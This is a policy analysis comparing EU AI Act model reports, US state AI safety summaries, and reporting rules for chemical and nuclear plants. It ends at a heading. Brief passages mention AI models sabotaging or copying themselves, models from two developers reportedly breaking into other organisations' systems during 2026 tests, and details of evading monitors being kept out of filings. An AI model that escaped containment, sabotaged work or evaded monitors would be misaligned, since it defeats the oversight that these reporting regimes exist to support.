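The Act doesn't prescribe a report, but the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets one out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

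### What the model report contains

The Code divides the report into five parts.

| Part | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| Description (Measure 7.1) | How it built the model; what the model can do and tends to do; how people have used it and will use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models; the principles and instructions the model is meant to follow |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail; how the company made its decision |
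| Evidence (7.3) | Estimates of each risk; all relevant test results and how testers obtained and scored them; every safety and security measure; plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| Outside reports (7.4) | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator |
| Wider changes (7.5) | Anything about the model that changes the general risk picture, such as a more efficient design or reasoning that humans find harder to read |

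This is close to a safety case. Under Measure 7.2, a developer that says risks remain low must also give its argument and name the conditions that would defeat it. An official can later check whether any of those conditions has come true. Every signatory must also assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. So a signatory couldn't leave out cyberattacks, as Anthropic did when it rated the dangers in its public report of August 2026.

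The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a company from showing only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in 10% of test runs, five random samples would contain no misbehaviour 59% of the time (0.9^5). With 50 samples, that falls to about 0.5%. The company must also include runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

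Signatories also publish a summarised version, without sensitive security and commercial details, where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator therefore receives a fuller report than the public does, which California's law does not guarantee.

### When a report is due

Three things can make a report due:

1. **Release.** The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the EU market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.
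2. **A material change.** The company updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for the model's safety. Examples are new abilities or tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were misleading.
3. **The calendar.** The company updates the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market.

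The company must send an update within five business days of approving it, but the Code requires only that it write the update within a "reasonable" time. The company must finish the update before releasing a deliberate change to a model.

The Code waives the six-monthly update in three cases: the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed; the company will release a more capable model within a month; or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. These waivers largely address the objection a company might raise that a fixed interval creates paperwork when nothing has happened. But the company need not tell the AI Office that it is relying on a waiver, so the office may be unable to tell whether a missing update was excused or forgotten. The US proposal of 2024 avoided this problem by making companies confirm that they had nothing to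 report.

Tying the main report to a model's release makes the reporting requirement easier to enforce. Launches are public, so the AI Office knows when a report is missing, whereas an emergency agency may not know that an internal model exists. But the AI Office does not approve releases, and the report can arrive on launch day. Under the Code, the company decides by its own criteria whether the risks are acceptable, and it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model if they are not.

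Companies must report incidents by separate deadlines, which range from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. The US state laws have no such rule. It is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be before the Act requires a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

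### Models that never reach the market

The Code covers internal use in several places. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and they list the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk that companies must consider. Delaney and colleagues point out that signatories must also protect against sabotage or self-copying by their own models. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify what a company should disclose about its internal deployments beyond a description of how it uses the model.

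The deadlines are a bigger problem, because both the first report and the six-monthly update depend on a model being on the market. As the Code is worded, no report would be due on Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. The AI Office might still learn something about it indirectly. A company's report on a released model must outline how the company will use other AI models to develop that model further, and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones. A careful reader could infer that a stronger internal model existed, but would not receive its test results.

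Lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself covers such models. Two provisions support the argument that it doesn't. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* page shows. A company could argue that in-house work on its next model is research.

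In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the AI Act covers models in regular internal use because such use is a form of deployment. Developers build their internal models into working systems, with tools and permissions, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its maker has put such a system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives an exception for purely internal processes, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk, so the most capable models don't qualify. Apollo Research accepts that training and experiments before any deployment are outside the Act, and that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models.

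Apollo Research has the better reading for a model that hundreds of employees use every day, because the exception would make little sense if every internal model were already outside the Act. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and a court could give more weight to the exclusions in the articles.

The dispute arose in practice in 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubted that the Act covered tests before a release, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. That argument would help the AI Office investigate an escape, but would not give it a report on the model beforehand.

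### Confidentiality and powers

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. An American developer might therefore have to withhold what it knew about the US government's classified tests of its model.

Under the Code, the AI Office handles the reports according to Article 78 of the Act, which requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, request only the information they strictly need, and keep it secure. The article does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings.

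The AI Office can also act on what it reads. It can demand documents and further information under Article 91, and if those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine for breaking the rules, ignoring a request or answering misleadingly is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

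The duties on model makers began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, does not seem to have changed the model reports. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes later dates for high-risk AI systems and new bans on sexual deepfakes, but no change to the duties on general-purpose models.

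The amended Act usefully adds Article 75a, which lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system whose maker also built the underlying model. A coding agent that a developer runs on its own model and uses internally might qualify, if the Act covers internal systems at all.

### Who has signed, and who reads the reports

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant here. Meta has not signed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

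For companies that have signed the Code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. Companies that haven't signed are still bound by the Act, but they have not promised to send this report on these dates. Meta hasn't signed, so the AI Office has to ask it for equivalent information and judge that information without an agreed template.

The AI Office began requesting information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, though Mondaq gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies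 were among the firms the Commission had contacted.

The questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Signatories should already have described their security and outside evaluations in their model reports. The AI Office may have found those reports too thin, wanted newer information, or wanted the same answers from companies that had not signed. Public accounts of its first months describe these requests but not what it learned from the reports, so there is no good evidence yet that a report has changed an official decision. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews), but the incidents had prompted those investigations.

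The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If they were spread over ten companies, each company would get between three and four people. They could read every report closely, but would struggle to repeat many of the tests. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who drafted the chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, the same staff could face many more reports on less dangerous models.

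The office can draw on outside help from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it has appointed as its lead scientific adviser, and from a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### Full reports or quarterly summaries

| | EU model report | State summary |
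|---|---|---|
| Due | At release, after a material change, and at least every six months for top models | Every three months by default |
| Contents | Prescribed in detail | Not prescribed |
| Test evidence | All relevant results, with samples | None required |
| Reader | A specialist AI regulator | An emergency agency, or an office in New York's financial regulator |
| Models never released | Disputed | Covered, if above 10^26 operations |

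The European design is clearly better on content and readership, because an official at the AI Office can test a company's conclusion against its evidence and demand more if the evidence is weak. The states do better on unreleased models, because their deadline does not depend on a launch. For example, if giving Claude Mythos Preview to its launch partners counted as placing it on the EU market, and this happened on 7 April 2026, the AI Office could have received an interim report that day and the full report as late as 28 April. A calendar-quarter summary would have reached California on 1 April.

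The European report takes much more work, but most of it is testing a responsible developer would do anyway. A company can cite earlier reports, cover several related models in one document and reuse assessments that are still valid. Smaller companies can give less detail. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about a major model, so the additional work for a company like that is probably modest.

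Theft is a more serious concern. A stolen state summary might reveal that a company considers its model dangerous, but a stolen model report could reveal the company's security measures, the known limits of its safeguards and its plans for the next six months. The Code requires only "access" to the report and lets the AI Office specify a secure channel, so officials could perhaps read the security section on the company's own system.

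American states could get much of the benefit with little extra work, because most of the leading developers have already promised to write the European report. New York's office could have a developer attach that report's reasons for proceeding and test results to its quarterly summary, leaving out the security section. The developer would have to write those parts separately for any model the European report did not cover. The EU could close its own gap by also requiring a report when a company starts to use a model extensively in-house. The drafters suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, so the first opportunity would come in 2027.

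## Chemical plants: reports to emergency planners and a breached federal database

American chemical plants have sent scheduled reports to emergency planners since 1988, and those reports are the closest precedent for the state AI summaries. Supporters of such reporting hope it will help officials prepare for disasters, while critics worry that someone could use the reports to cause one. Events have tested both claims. In April 2013 a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, exploded and killed 12 emergency responders, although the company had told the fire department what it stored. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the federal system that held chemical plants' security plans.

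### Three kinds of filing

Most US rules on chemical accidents date from after 1984, when a gas release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA). Under the act, each state has an emergency response commission, and local committees of officials, emergency responders and industry representatives plan for accidents. Plants send these bodies a yearly inventory of their chemicals. Separately, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects risk management plans. The Department of Homeland Security collected security filings under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme that began in 2007 and lost its legal authority in July 2023.

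The table draws mainly on the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a federal investigation report that also explains how the three duties work.

| | Chemical inventory (EPCRA Tier II form) | Risk management plan | CFATS security filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | State commission, local committee and fire department | EPA | Department of Homeland Security |
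| Due | By 1 March every year | At least every five years | When a plant held a listed chemical above a threshold |
| Contents | Each chemical's name, approximate quantity, storage method and location | Accident scenarios, five-year accident history, prevention and emergency programmes | Chemicals held; for high-risk plants, also a vulnerability assessment and a security plan |
| Public access | On request | Restricted for the accident scenarios | Confidential |

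The inventory duty starts at 10,000 pounds for most hazardous chemicals and at 500 pounds or less for those on a list of extremely hazardous substances.

Some events also require a report. A plant that accidentally releases a dangerous chemical must telephone the planners immediately and follow up in writing within 30 days, according to EPA's *Summary of EPCRA Regulations and Stakeholder Responsibilities* (2022). Certain changes require an early update to the risk management plan. For example, a plant that brings in a new listed chemical must make the update by the day the quantity first exceeds the threshold. None of the state AI laws has a similar rule for a new model.

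EPA designed the risk management plan as a form. It consists mostly of yes/no answers, tick boxes and numbers, with a short prose summary, according to EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). Plants can't submit much detail this way, but officials could search and compare the roughly 15,000 plans that EPA had received by 2000. Officials who receive AI summaries have no standard form for comparing them.

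CFATS collected information in stages:

1. A plant holding enough of any of 322 listed chemicals completed an online survey called a Top-Screen.
2. The department used the survey to decide whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, placed it provisionally in one of four tiers.
3. A high-risk plant sent in an assessment of its vulnerabilities, and the department made a final decision on its tier.
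4. The plant submitted a security plan. The department reviewed it, inspected the site and approved the plan if it was adequate.

By September 2015 the department had received more than 50,000 surveys but classed only 3,182 plants as high-risk, so it asked for the most sensitive documents only where the danger seemed to justify them. A state could likewise ask AI developers for a short summary first, and for more only when the summary was worrying.

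The emergency agencies that receive AI summaries in Illinois and California already take part in this system. IEMA-OHS acts as Illinois's commission and collects the chemical inventories. California's commission is part of Cal OES, but plants there file through a statewide online system that local agencies check.

### What the plant in West had filed

Planners need to know about a hazard before the emergency starts. EPA's *Guide to EPCRA* (2025) explains that plants provide information so that state and local bodies can develop emergency response plans. The plans name the people in charge, set out evacuation routes and include a schedule of exercises. With a good plan, firefighters can decide in advance which fires not to approach.

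In West, the right people received the filing but did not turn it into a plan. The West Fertilizer Company stored anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas kept in pressurised tanks, and ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser that can explode in a fire. The company and local officials treated the two chemicals very differently.

| | Anhydrous ammonia | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the company reported | 34,000 pounds | 80,000–120,000 pounds |
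| Yearly inventory | In every report from 2000 to 2012 | Only in the 2012 report |
| Risk management plan | Filed with EPA | Not required, because the chemical was not on EPA's list |
| County emergency plan | Left out, though it should have been included | Left out |
| Fire department drills at the plant | Some | None |

On 17 April 2013 the building caught fire and the ammonium nitrate detonated. The explosion killed 15 people, including the 12 emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

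Some of the firefighters knew that ammonium nitrate was on the site but did not expect it to explode. The inventory form listed the chemical's quantity and location but not how it would behave in a burning wooden building. The manufacturer's safety sheet carried a warning that it could detonate if heated in a confined space, but the Chemical Safety Board found no record that the fire department had consulted the sheet during the fire. The 349-page manual that Texas used to certify firefighters for work with hazardous materials mentioned the fertiliser twice and did not cover its explosion hazard.

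The firefighters also had little time. Photographs show the flames growing between 7.42 and 7.45 p.m., and the detonation came at about 7.51. The Board thought a plan for this site might have led the firefighters to stand back and let the building burn. But nothing required the fire department to inspect the plant or hold a drill after receiving the inventory.

The county's planning committee left the plant out of its emergency plan because of a legal mistake. EPCRA exempts fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, and the committee reported that the state had agreed the exemption applied. But the exemption covers only inventory reporting, not emergency planning for extremely hazardous substances such as ammonia. In EPA's view, it also doesn't cover chemicals kept for blending, and the plant blended fertiliser for its customers. The plant sent in its inventories, but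 the officials who received them believed it didn't have to.

Two months before the explosion, a nearby school evacuated its pupils because of smoke from the plant. The company was burning pallets and brush and had not warned the school. The Board suggested that the company could have shared such plans through the local committee, but found no record of the company on the committee's attendance lists for more than 21 years.

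The company also did not send the CFATS survey until after the explosion, when it learned that it had not complied with the rule. The Department of Homeland Security had therefore not known about the ammonium nitrate, although the company held about 60 times the relevant threshold. The Board thought that a security inspection might have drawn attention to how the company stored the chemical. That is possible, but the inspectors would have been looking for ways a terrorist could steal or attack it, not for fire hazards.

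A state AI office should notice missing reports much more easily, because it has only a handful of large developers to check. Homeland Security could not easily tell which of many thousands of businesses had failed to send a survey.

### Did the filings help at all?

The best evidence that they did is the difference between the two chemicals. The Chemical Safety Board found that the plant's staff and the emergency responders were more aware of the danger from ammonia than from the other chemical, and it attributed this to EPA's risk management rule, which covered only ammonia. The comparison is useful because the company, the site and the fire department were the same for both.

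However, the rule also required the company to review the hazards of its ammonia and run a programme to prevent accidents, so the filing may not have made much of the difference. Firefighters might have worried more about a toxic gas even without the rule. The Board found no evidence that the company had shared its risk management plan with the fire department or the county committee. The most recent plan, from 2011, did not list fire or explosion among the major hazards.

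The comparison supports regulating the right hazards more strongly than it supports collecting reports. EPA's list omitted ammonium nitrate, and the states' computing threshold can similarly exclude a capable AI model. If a developer's most dangerous model falls below the threshold, the developer's summaries could direct officials' attention to the wrong model.

West also shows that the law should give the recipient a specific task. The Board recommended that EPA explain how emergency responders should use the inventories in training, drills and planning, and emphasise yearly exercises. An AI law could similarly require the receiving agency to record, for each summary, who read it and whether it called for any preparation. That would help most with the few findings planners can use, such as a sudden rise in a model's ability to break into hospital computers.

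Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, the operator of a high-hazard site must send a safety report to a national authority and review it at least every five years. The authority must examine the report and tell the operator its conclusions. In the United States, EPA can audit a risk management plan but does not have to respond to each one, and California does not even require Cal OES to read an AI summary. Seveso III also covers ammonium nitrate and, as the Chemical Safety Board notes, requires governments to consider the distance between hazardous sites and homes. In West, Texas, a nursing home, an apartment complex and several schools stood near the plant.

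### EPA's changing rule

EPA's requirements for preventing accidents have changed with almost every president since the explosion. The agency expanded the risk management rule in 2017, cut it back in 2019 and expanded it again in 2024. Many of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), and each new version led to lawsuits.

On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to cut the rule back again. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists changes to 14 parts of the rule, including outside audits, emergency exercises, public access to information and the notification of communities and emergency responders. The list does not include the addition of ammonium nitrate to the chemicals covered, which the Chemical Safety Board had recommended ten years earlier. The public comment period has closed, and in August Spencer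 Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule later in the year.

EPA argues that some requirements burden companies even though no specific data show that they have reduced accidents or would do so. This is a weak reason to drop a safeguard against rare disasters, because even an effective safeguard may take decades to have a visible effect on accident data. But opponents of the AI summaries could use the same argument. States could answer it better if they recorded, from the start, the problems that the summaries helped them find.

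Plants have had to file their plans throughout these changes, but the audits and exercises, which help outsiders judge whether a plan is any good, have had much less political protection.

### The compromise over worst-case scenarios

Each risk management plan includes a worst-case scenario, in which all of the chemical in the plant's largest vessel or pipe escapes. The plant estimates how far the harm would spread and how many people live within that distance. Congress had made the plans public, and EPA intended to post them online.

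The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for targets without leaving a record. EPA agreed not to post the scenarios. But officials then worried that a public-records request could force EPA to release them electronically, so Congress intervened in August 1999.

U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the scenarios from such requests for a year. During that year, the government had to assess the danger of posting them and the safety benefits of disclosure, then write permanent rules.

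In assessing the danger, the Department of Justice noted that law enforcement had twice in the previous two years caught domestic terrorist groups planning to cause a chemical release. EPA and the Department of Justice wrote that an online database would offer terrorists "one-stop shopping". The most dangerous details were the distance a release would reach and the population within that distance, because an attacker could use them to compare plants. Details of protective equipment were the least useful to an attacker, or were already public.

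EPA assessed the benefits of disclosure and concluded that it would probably reduce accidents significantly. Its main evidence was an existing public database of toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%, and bad publicity seemed to have pushed some companies to act. EPA accepted that other factors had contributed to the decline.

Public reports could put much pressure on companies only if they were also easy to access. About 560,000 facilities had to report their chemicals to local committees, but the committees received only about 3,500 requests a year for that information, or one for every 160 facilities. With so few people asking to see it, the information could have put little pressure on companies, even though it was legally public.

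The final rule, which EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) explains, gave people several kinds of access:

- At federal reading rooms, anyone with photo identification could read the scenarios for up to 10 plants a month, as well as those for plants near their home or work. They could take handwritten notes but not copies.
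- The rest of each plan, without the details most useful to an attacker, would go online.
- Anyone could enter an address into an online tool and learn whether it might lie within a plant's danger zone, without seeing the scenario itself.

The rule called for at least 50 reading rooms, and the government set up 55, according to EPA.

The limit of 10 plants a month made it hard to copy the whole database by hand, because one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 plans. The same limit would not protect AI summaries, since a visitor could read every large developer's file in the first month.

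The fear that a database would give terrorists one-stop shopping for targets also applies less to AI. A terrorist might not know which of 15,000 plants stood beside a large town, but the companies that build the most powerful models are well known. A stolen AI summary would be dangerous because of what it revealed about one company's weaknesses. States therefore need to control what each document contains more than how many documents a person can see.

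The address tool is a better model, because it gave people a usable conclusion without the details an attacker would want. A state could publish each developer's risk ratings and keep the reasons confidential. Anthropic already publishes its own ratings.

Under the compromise, Congress gave state and local officials access to the scenarios but threatened them with fines of up to $1 million a year for wilfully disclosing them to the public. EPA found that many officials then refused to obtain or discuss the scenarios for fear of disclosing something by accident. The law did not punish accidental disclosure, and it allowed officials to tell the public the substance of a scenario as long as they did not hand out the form or the database.

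A state that wants officials to use AI summaries should therefore tell them plainly what they may discuss and with whom. The 1999 law at least let officials share scenarios with their counterparts in neighbouring states, whereas California and Illinois have not expressly authorised their officials to share AI summaries.

### The 2024 break-in

Plants sent their CFATS filings through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps others defend their computer systems, ran it. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the system collected four main kinds of information:

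| Filing | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | The plant's name and address; the quantity, concentration and storage of its chemicals |
| Vulnerability assessment | Physical and cyber security features and their locations; how the plant shipped and received chemicals |
| Security plan | Fences, locks, alarms and cyber controls; how the plant had dealt with its weaknesses |
| Staff vetting | Names, dates of birth, and citizenship or gender; sometimes passport numbers |

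Between 23 and 26 January 2024 an intruder got into an Ivanti remote-access device connected to the system. The intruder installed a webshell, a program for sending commands to a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA detected the activity on 26 January, took the system offline and began an investigation.

Investigators found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. CISA had encrypted all the files, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. But CISA could not rule out theft, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and it notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people.

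CISA (2024) dated its letter to the companies 20 June, 146 days after it detected the intrusion. The letter was its first official disclosure that the intruder had reached the chemical system, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. Journalists had reported the incident in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, so a company could have learned of it from the news three months before the letter.

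CISA's advice was fairly modest. It encouraged plants to keep up their physical and cyber security, told account holders to change any other password that matched the one they had used for the system, and told companies with Ivanti devices to read its security alert. CISA also offered identity protection to people the programme had vetted. It had never had permission to collect their contact details, which protected their privacy but made them harder to warn, so it asked the plants to notify them.

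### How strong is the security objection?

Industry groups had warned that California would have to protect the AI summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. The break-in supports that warning, because a state emergency agency or financial regulator can't promise better security than the federal cybersecurity agency, which failed to keep an intruder out of a system full of security plans.

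Attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti devices more widely at the time, so the intruder may simply have found a vulnerable machine without seeking the chemical files. A state office could suffer the same kind of break-in even if nobody had singled out its files.

The breach also helps show which safeguards would work. The state AI laws allow only officials with authority or a need to know to see the reports. This reduces the risk of a leak by staff but does not stop an outsider who gets in through a faulty device. Encryption with the keys stored separately seems to have protected the data more in 2024, and a state could adopt it without new legislation.

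The government could also have removed old files. CFATS had stopped operating when its authority lapsed six months before the break-in, but the system still held the programme's sensitive documents. AI summaries are worth keeping as a record for investigators, but officials rarely need immediate access to summaries of retired models and could move them to offline storage.

Warning developers faster would take little effort. An AI developer that learned of a stolen summary could change its passwords, monitors and access rules within days, whereas a chemical plant can't quickly move its tanks. If the warning took 146 days, which is longer than a quarter, a developer might send its next quarterly summary to an office without knowing that someone had broken into it. States should promise to notify developers within 72 hours of detecting an intrusion, the same deadline that New York and Illinois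 set for developers to report critical safety incidents.

The most reliable safeguard is to leave the most dangerous details out of the file. Someone who stole a plant's Top-Screen survey would learn which chemicals it held, but someone who stole its security plan would also learn about its locks and alarms. A short AI summary with ratings, test results and failed safeguards is closer to the survey, provided that the developer has already fixed the failures it describes. Instructions for evading a company's monitors are closer to the security plan, and officials can read those at the developer's office. The security objection therefore justifies limiting what the states collect, but not giving up the reports altogether.

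## Nuclear plants: scheduled reports to an expert regulator

American nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which employs reactor engineers, keeps inspectors at every site and can order a plant to shut down. The emergency planners in West, Texas, lacked such expertise and powers. Two failures of reporting in the nuclear industry are well documented. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the plant's operator kept an alarming tsunami estimate from its regulator for almost three years. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, a reactor corroded badly while its owner's reports looked good.

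### What a plant reports, and when

The NRC requires some reports on fixed dates and others after certain events. The table lists the main ones for operating plants, with section numbers from Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Report | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the safety analysis | 50.71(e) | Every year or six months after each refuelling, and never more than 24 months apart |
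| Performance indicators | An oversight programme that all plants have joined | Every quarter |
| Prompt notification of an event | 50.72 | One, four or eight hours, depending on the event |
| Written event report | 50.73 | 60 days after discovery |
| Other information with significant implications for public safety | 50.9(b) | Two working days after the company identifies it as significant |

The safety analysis is the nuclear equivalent of a safety case. A company writes it to get a licence and must then keep it current. *Maintenance of records, making of reports*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires the company to send replacement pages and mark each changed passage, for example with a line in the margin. A company officer must certify either that the update presents the changes accurately or that there were none.

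State AI offices could copy these rules at almost no cost. If each report marked its changes, an official could immediately see what was different from last quarter.

California's duty is broader in one respect, because companies must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The nuclear rule covers analyses that the NRC required or requested and those that support certain changes to the plant, so a nuclear company that studied a danger purely on its own initiative might not have to include the result.

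The quarterly indicators are simple numbers, which the NRC rates green, white, yellow or red. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. A plant with four such shutdowns in 8,000 hours would score 3.5, above the limit of 3 for green, and would probably get extra inspection. Nobody has agreed on similar limits for AI, but an official could still compare a developer's figures from quarter to quarter.

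The NRC wants prompt notification when it may have to act immediately to protect the public, or when it needs accurate information to answer public concern. According to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a company must tell state or local agencies and then the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report a shutdown that its licence conditions require, and eight hours to report serious damage to a safety barrier.

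Many of these events harm nobody. The eight-hour rule covers any condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the only fault was a mistake in an engineering analysis. But most types of critical safety incident in the state AI laws require actual harm. During an event, a company must also tell the NRC about any plant behaviour it does not understand. An equivalent rule for AI would be valuable, because developers often see odd behaviour in a model long before they can explain it.

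Many other countries also require a full review of each plant about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that interval, and European Union law sets it as the maximum. The operator compares the plant with current standards as well as with its original licence, and examines ageing equipment, accidents elsewhere and new knowledge about hazards. The regulator can then require improvements. The United States has no such review, and the NRC relies on continuous oversight instead.

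### Inspectors and the 2026 overhaul

Much of that oversight is in-person inspection of equipment. Each operating plant normally has two resident inspectors, who are NRC employees working there full time. Specialists also visit from regional offices. The NRC spent roughly 4,500 hours inspecting the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland in 2018, according to The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*.

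On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the agency's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The resident inspectors will stay, although the NRC reported that seven of their offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025. Two new yearly inspections will replace eight of the 11 security procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). By 2028 plant owners will run their own security drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

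The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that several kinds of inspection take a lot of time but find little. This is a reasonable argument for moving inspectors to more dangerous equipment, but a weaker one for cutting inspection hours, because companies may take more care when they expect a visit. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

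The commissioners also changed the test for which findings count as more than minor (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low significance as a result, so a later fall in the number of findings will be poor evidence that plants have improved.

Reporting rules have changed less so far. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to update the rules on non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. An NRC analysis in 2022 had concluded that the agency could drop six of the notifications. An earlier NRC draft aimed to remove reports that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or duplicated other sources.

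The NRC had planned to finish that work in February 2028. It then merged the work into a wider rule due on 23 November 2026, according to NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). The schedule also called for a proposal in May, but the proposal came out four months late. The NRC called its final rule on reusing test data from military and government reactors the first major change to its reactor regulations under President Trump's 2025 order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

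The NRC kept the basic timetable in Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors. Those plants must update their safety analyses at least every 24 months (eCFR, *Updating Final Safety Analysis Reports*), and the one-, four- and eight-hour notifications remain (eCFR). As with chemical plants, deregulation has so far affected the duty to file less than the inspections that help officials judge whether a filing is true.

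### What the public can read

The NRC publishes most of what plants send it, including event notifications, written event reports and indicators. Companies can ask it to withhold trade secrets, but they have to give reasons. The NRC also withholds security plans and other details that would help an attacker.

The state AI laws take the opposite approach and exempt the whole summary from public-records requests. Publication lets outsiders do some of the checking. David Lochbaum, a former nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, spent years using public NRC documents to compare near misses and criticise the agency's responses. A larger share of an AI summary may be sensitive, but a state could still require developers to justify each part they wanted to keep secret.

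The industry also has its own confidential system. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, evaluate and grade each site about every two years. INPO does not publish the evaluations. NRC staff can read them but generally do not keep copies, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's separate reports on safety-related events, which the industry had supplied voluntarily.

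INPO's confidentiality works partly because people with power over a plant still learn the result. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, and they know that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all plants. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. A confidential summary of an AI company's risk assessments has no comparable audience, because the state official who reads it may have little power over the company and competitors never see it.

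### The tsunami estimate

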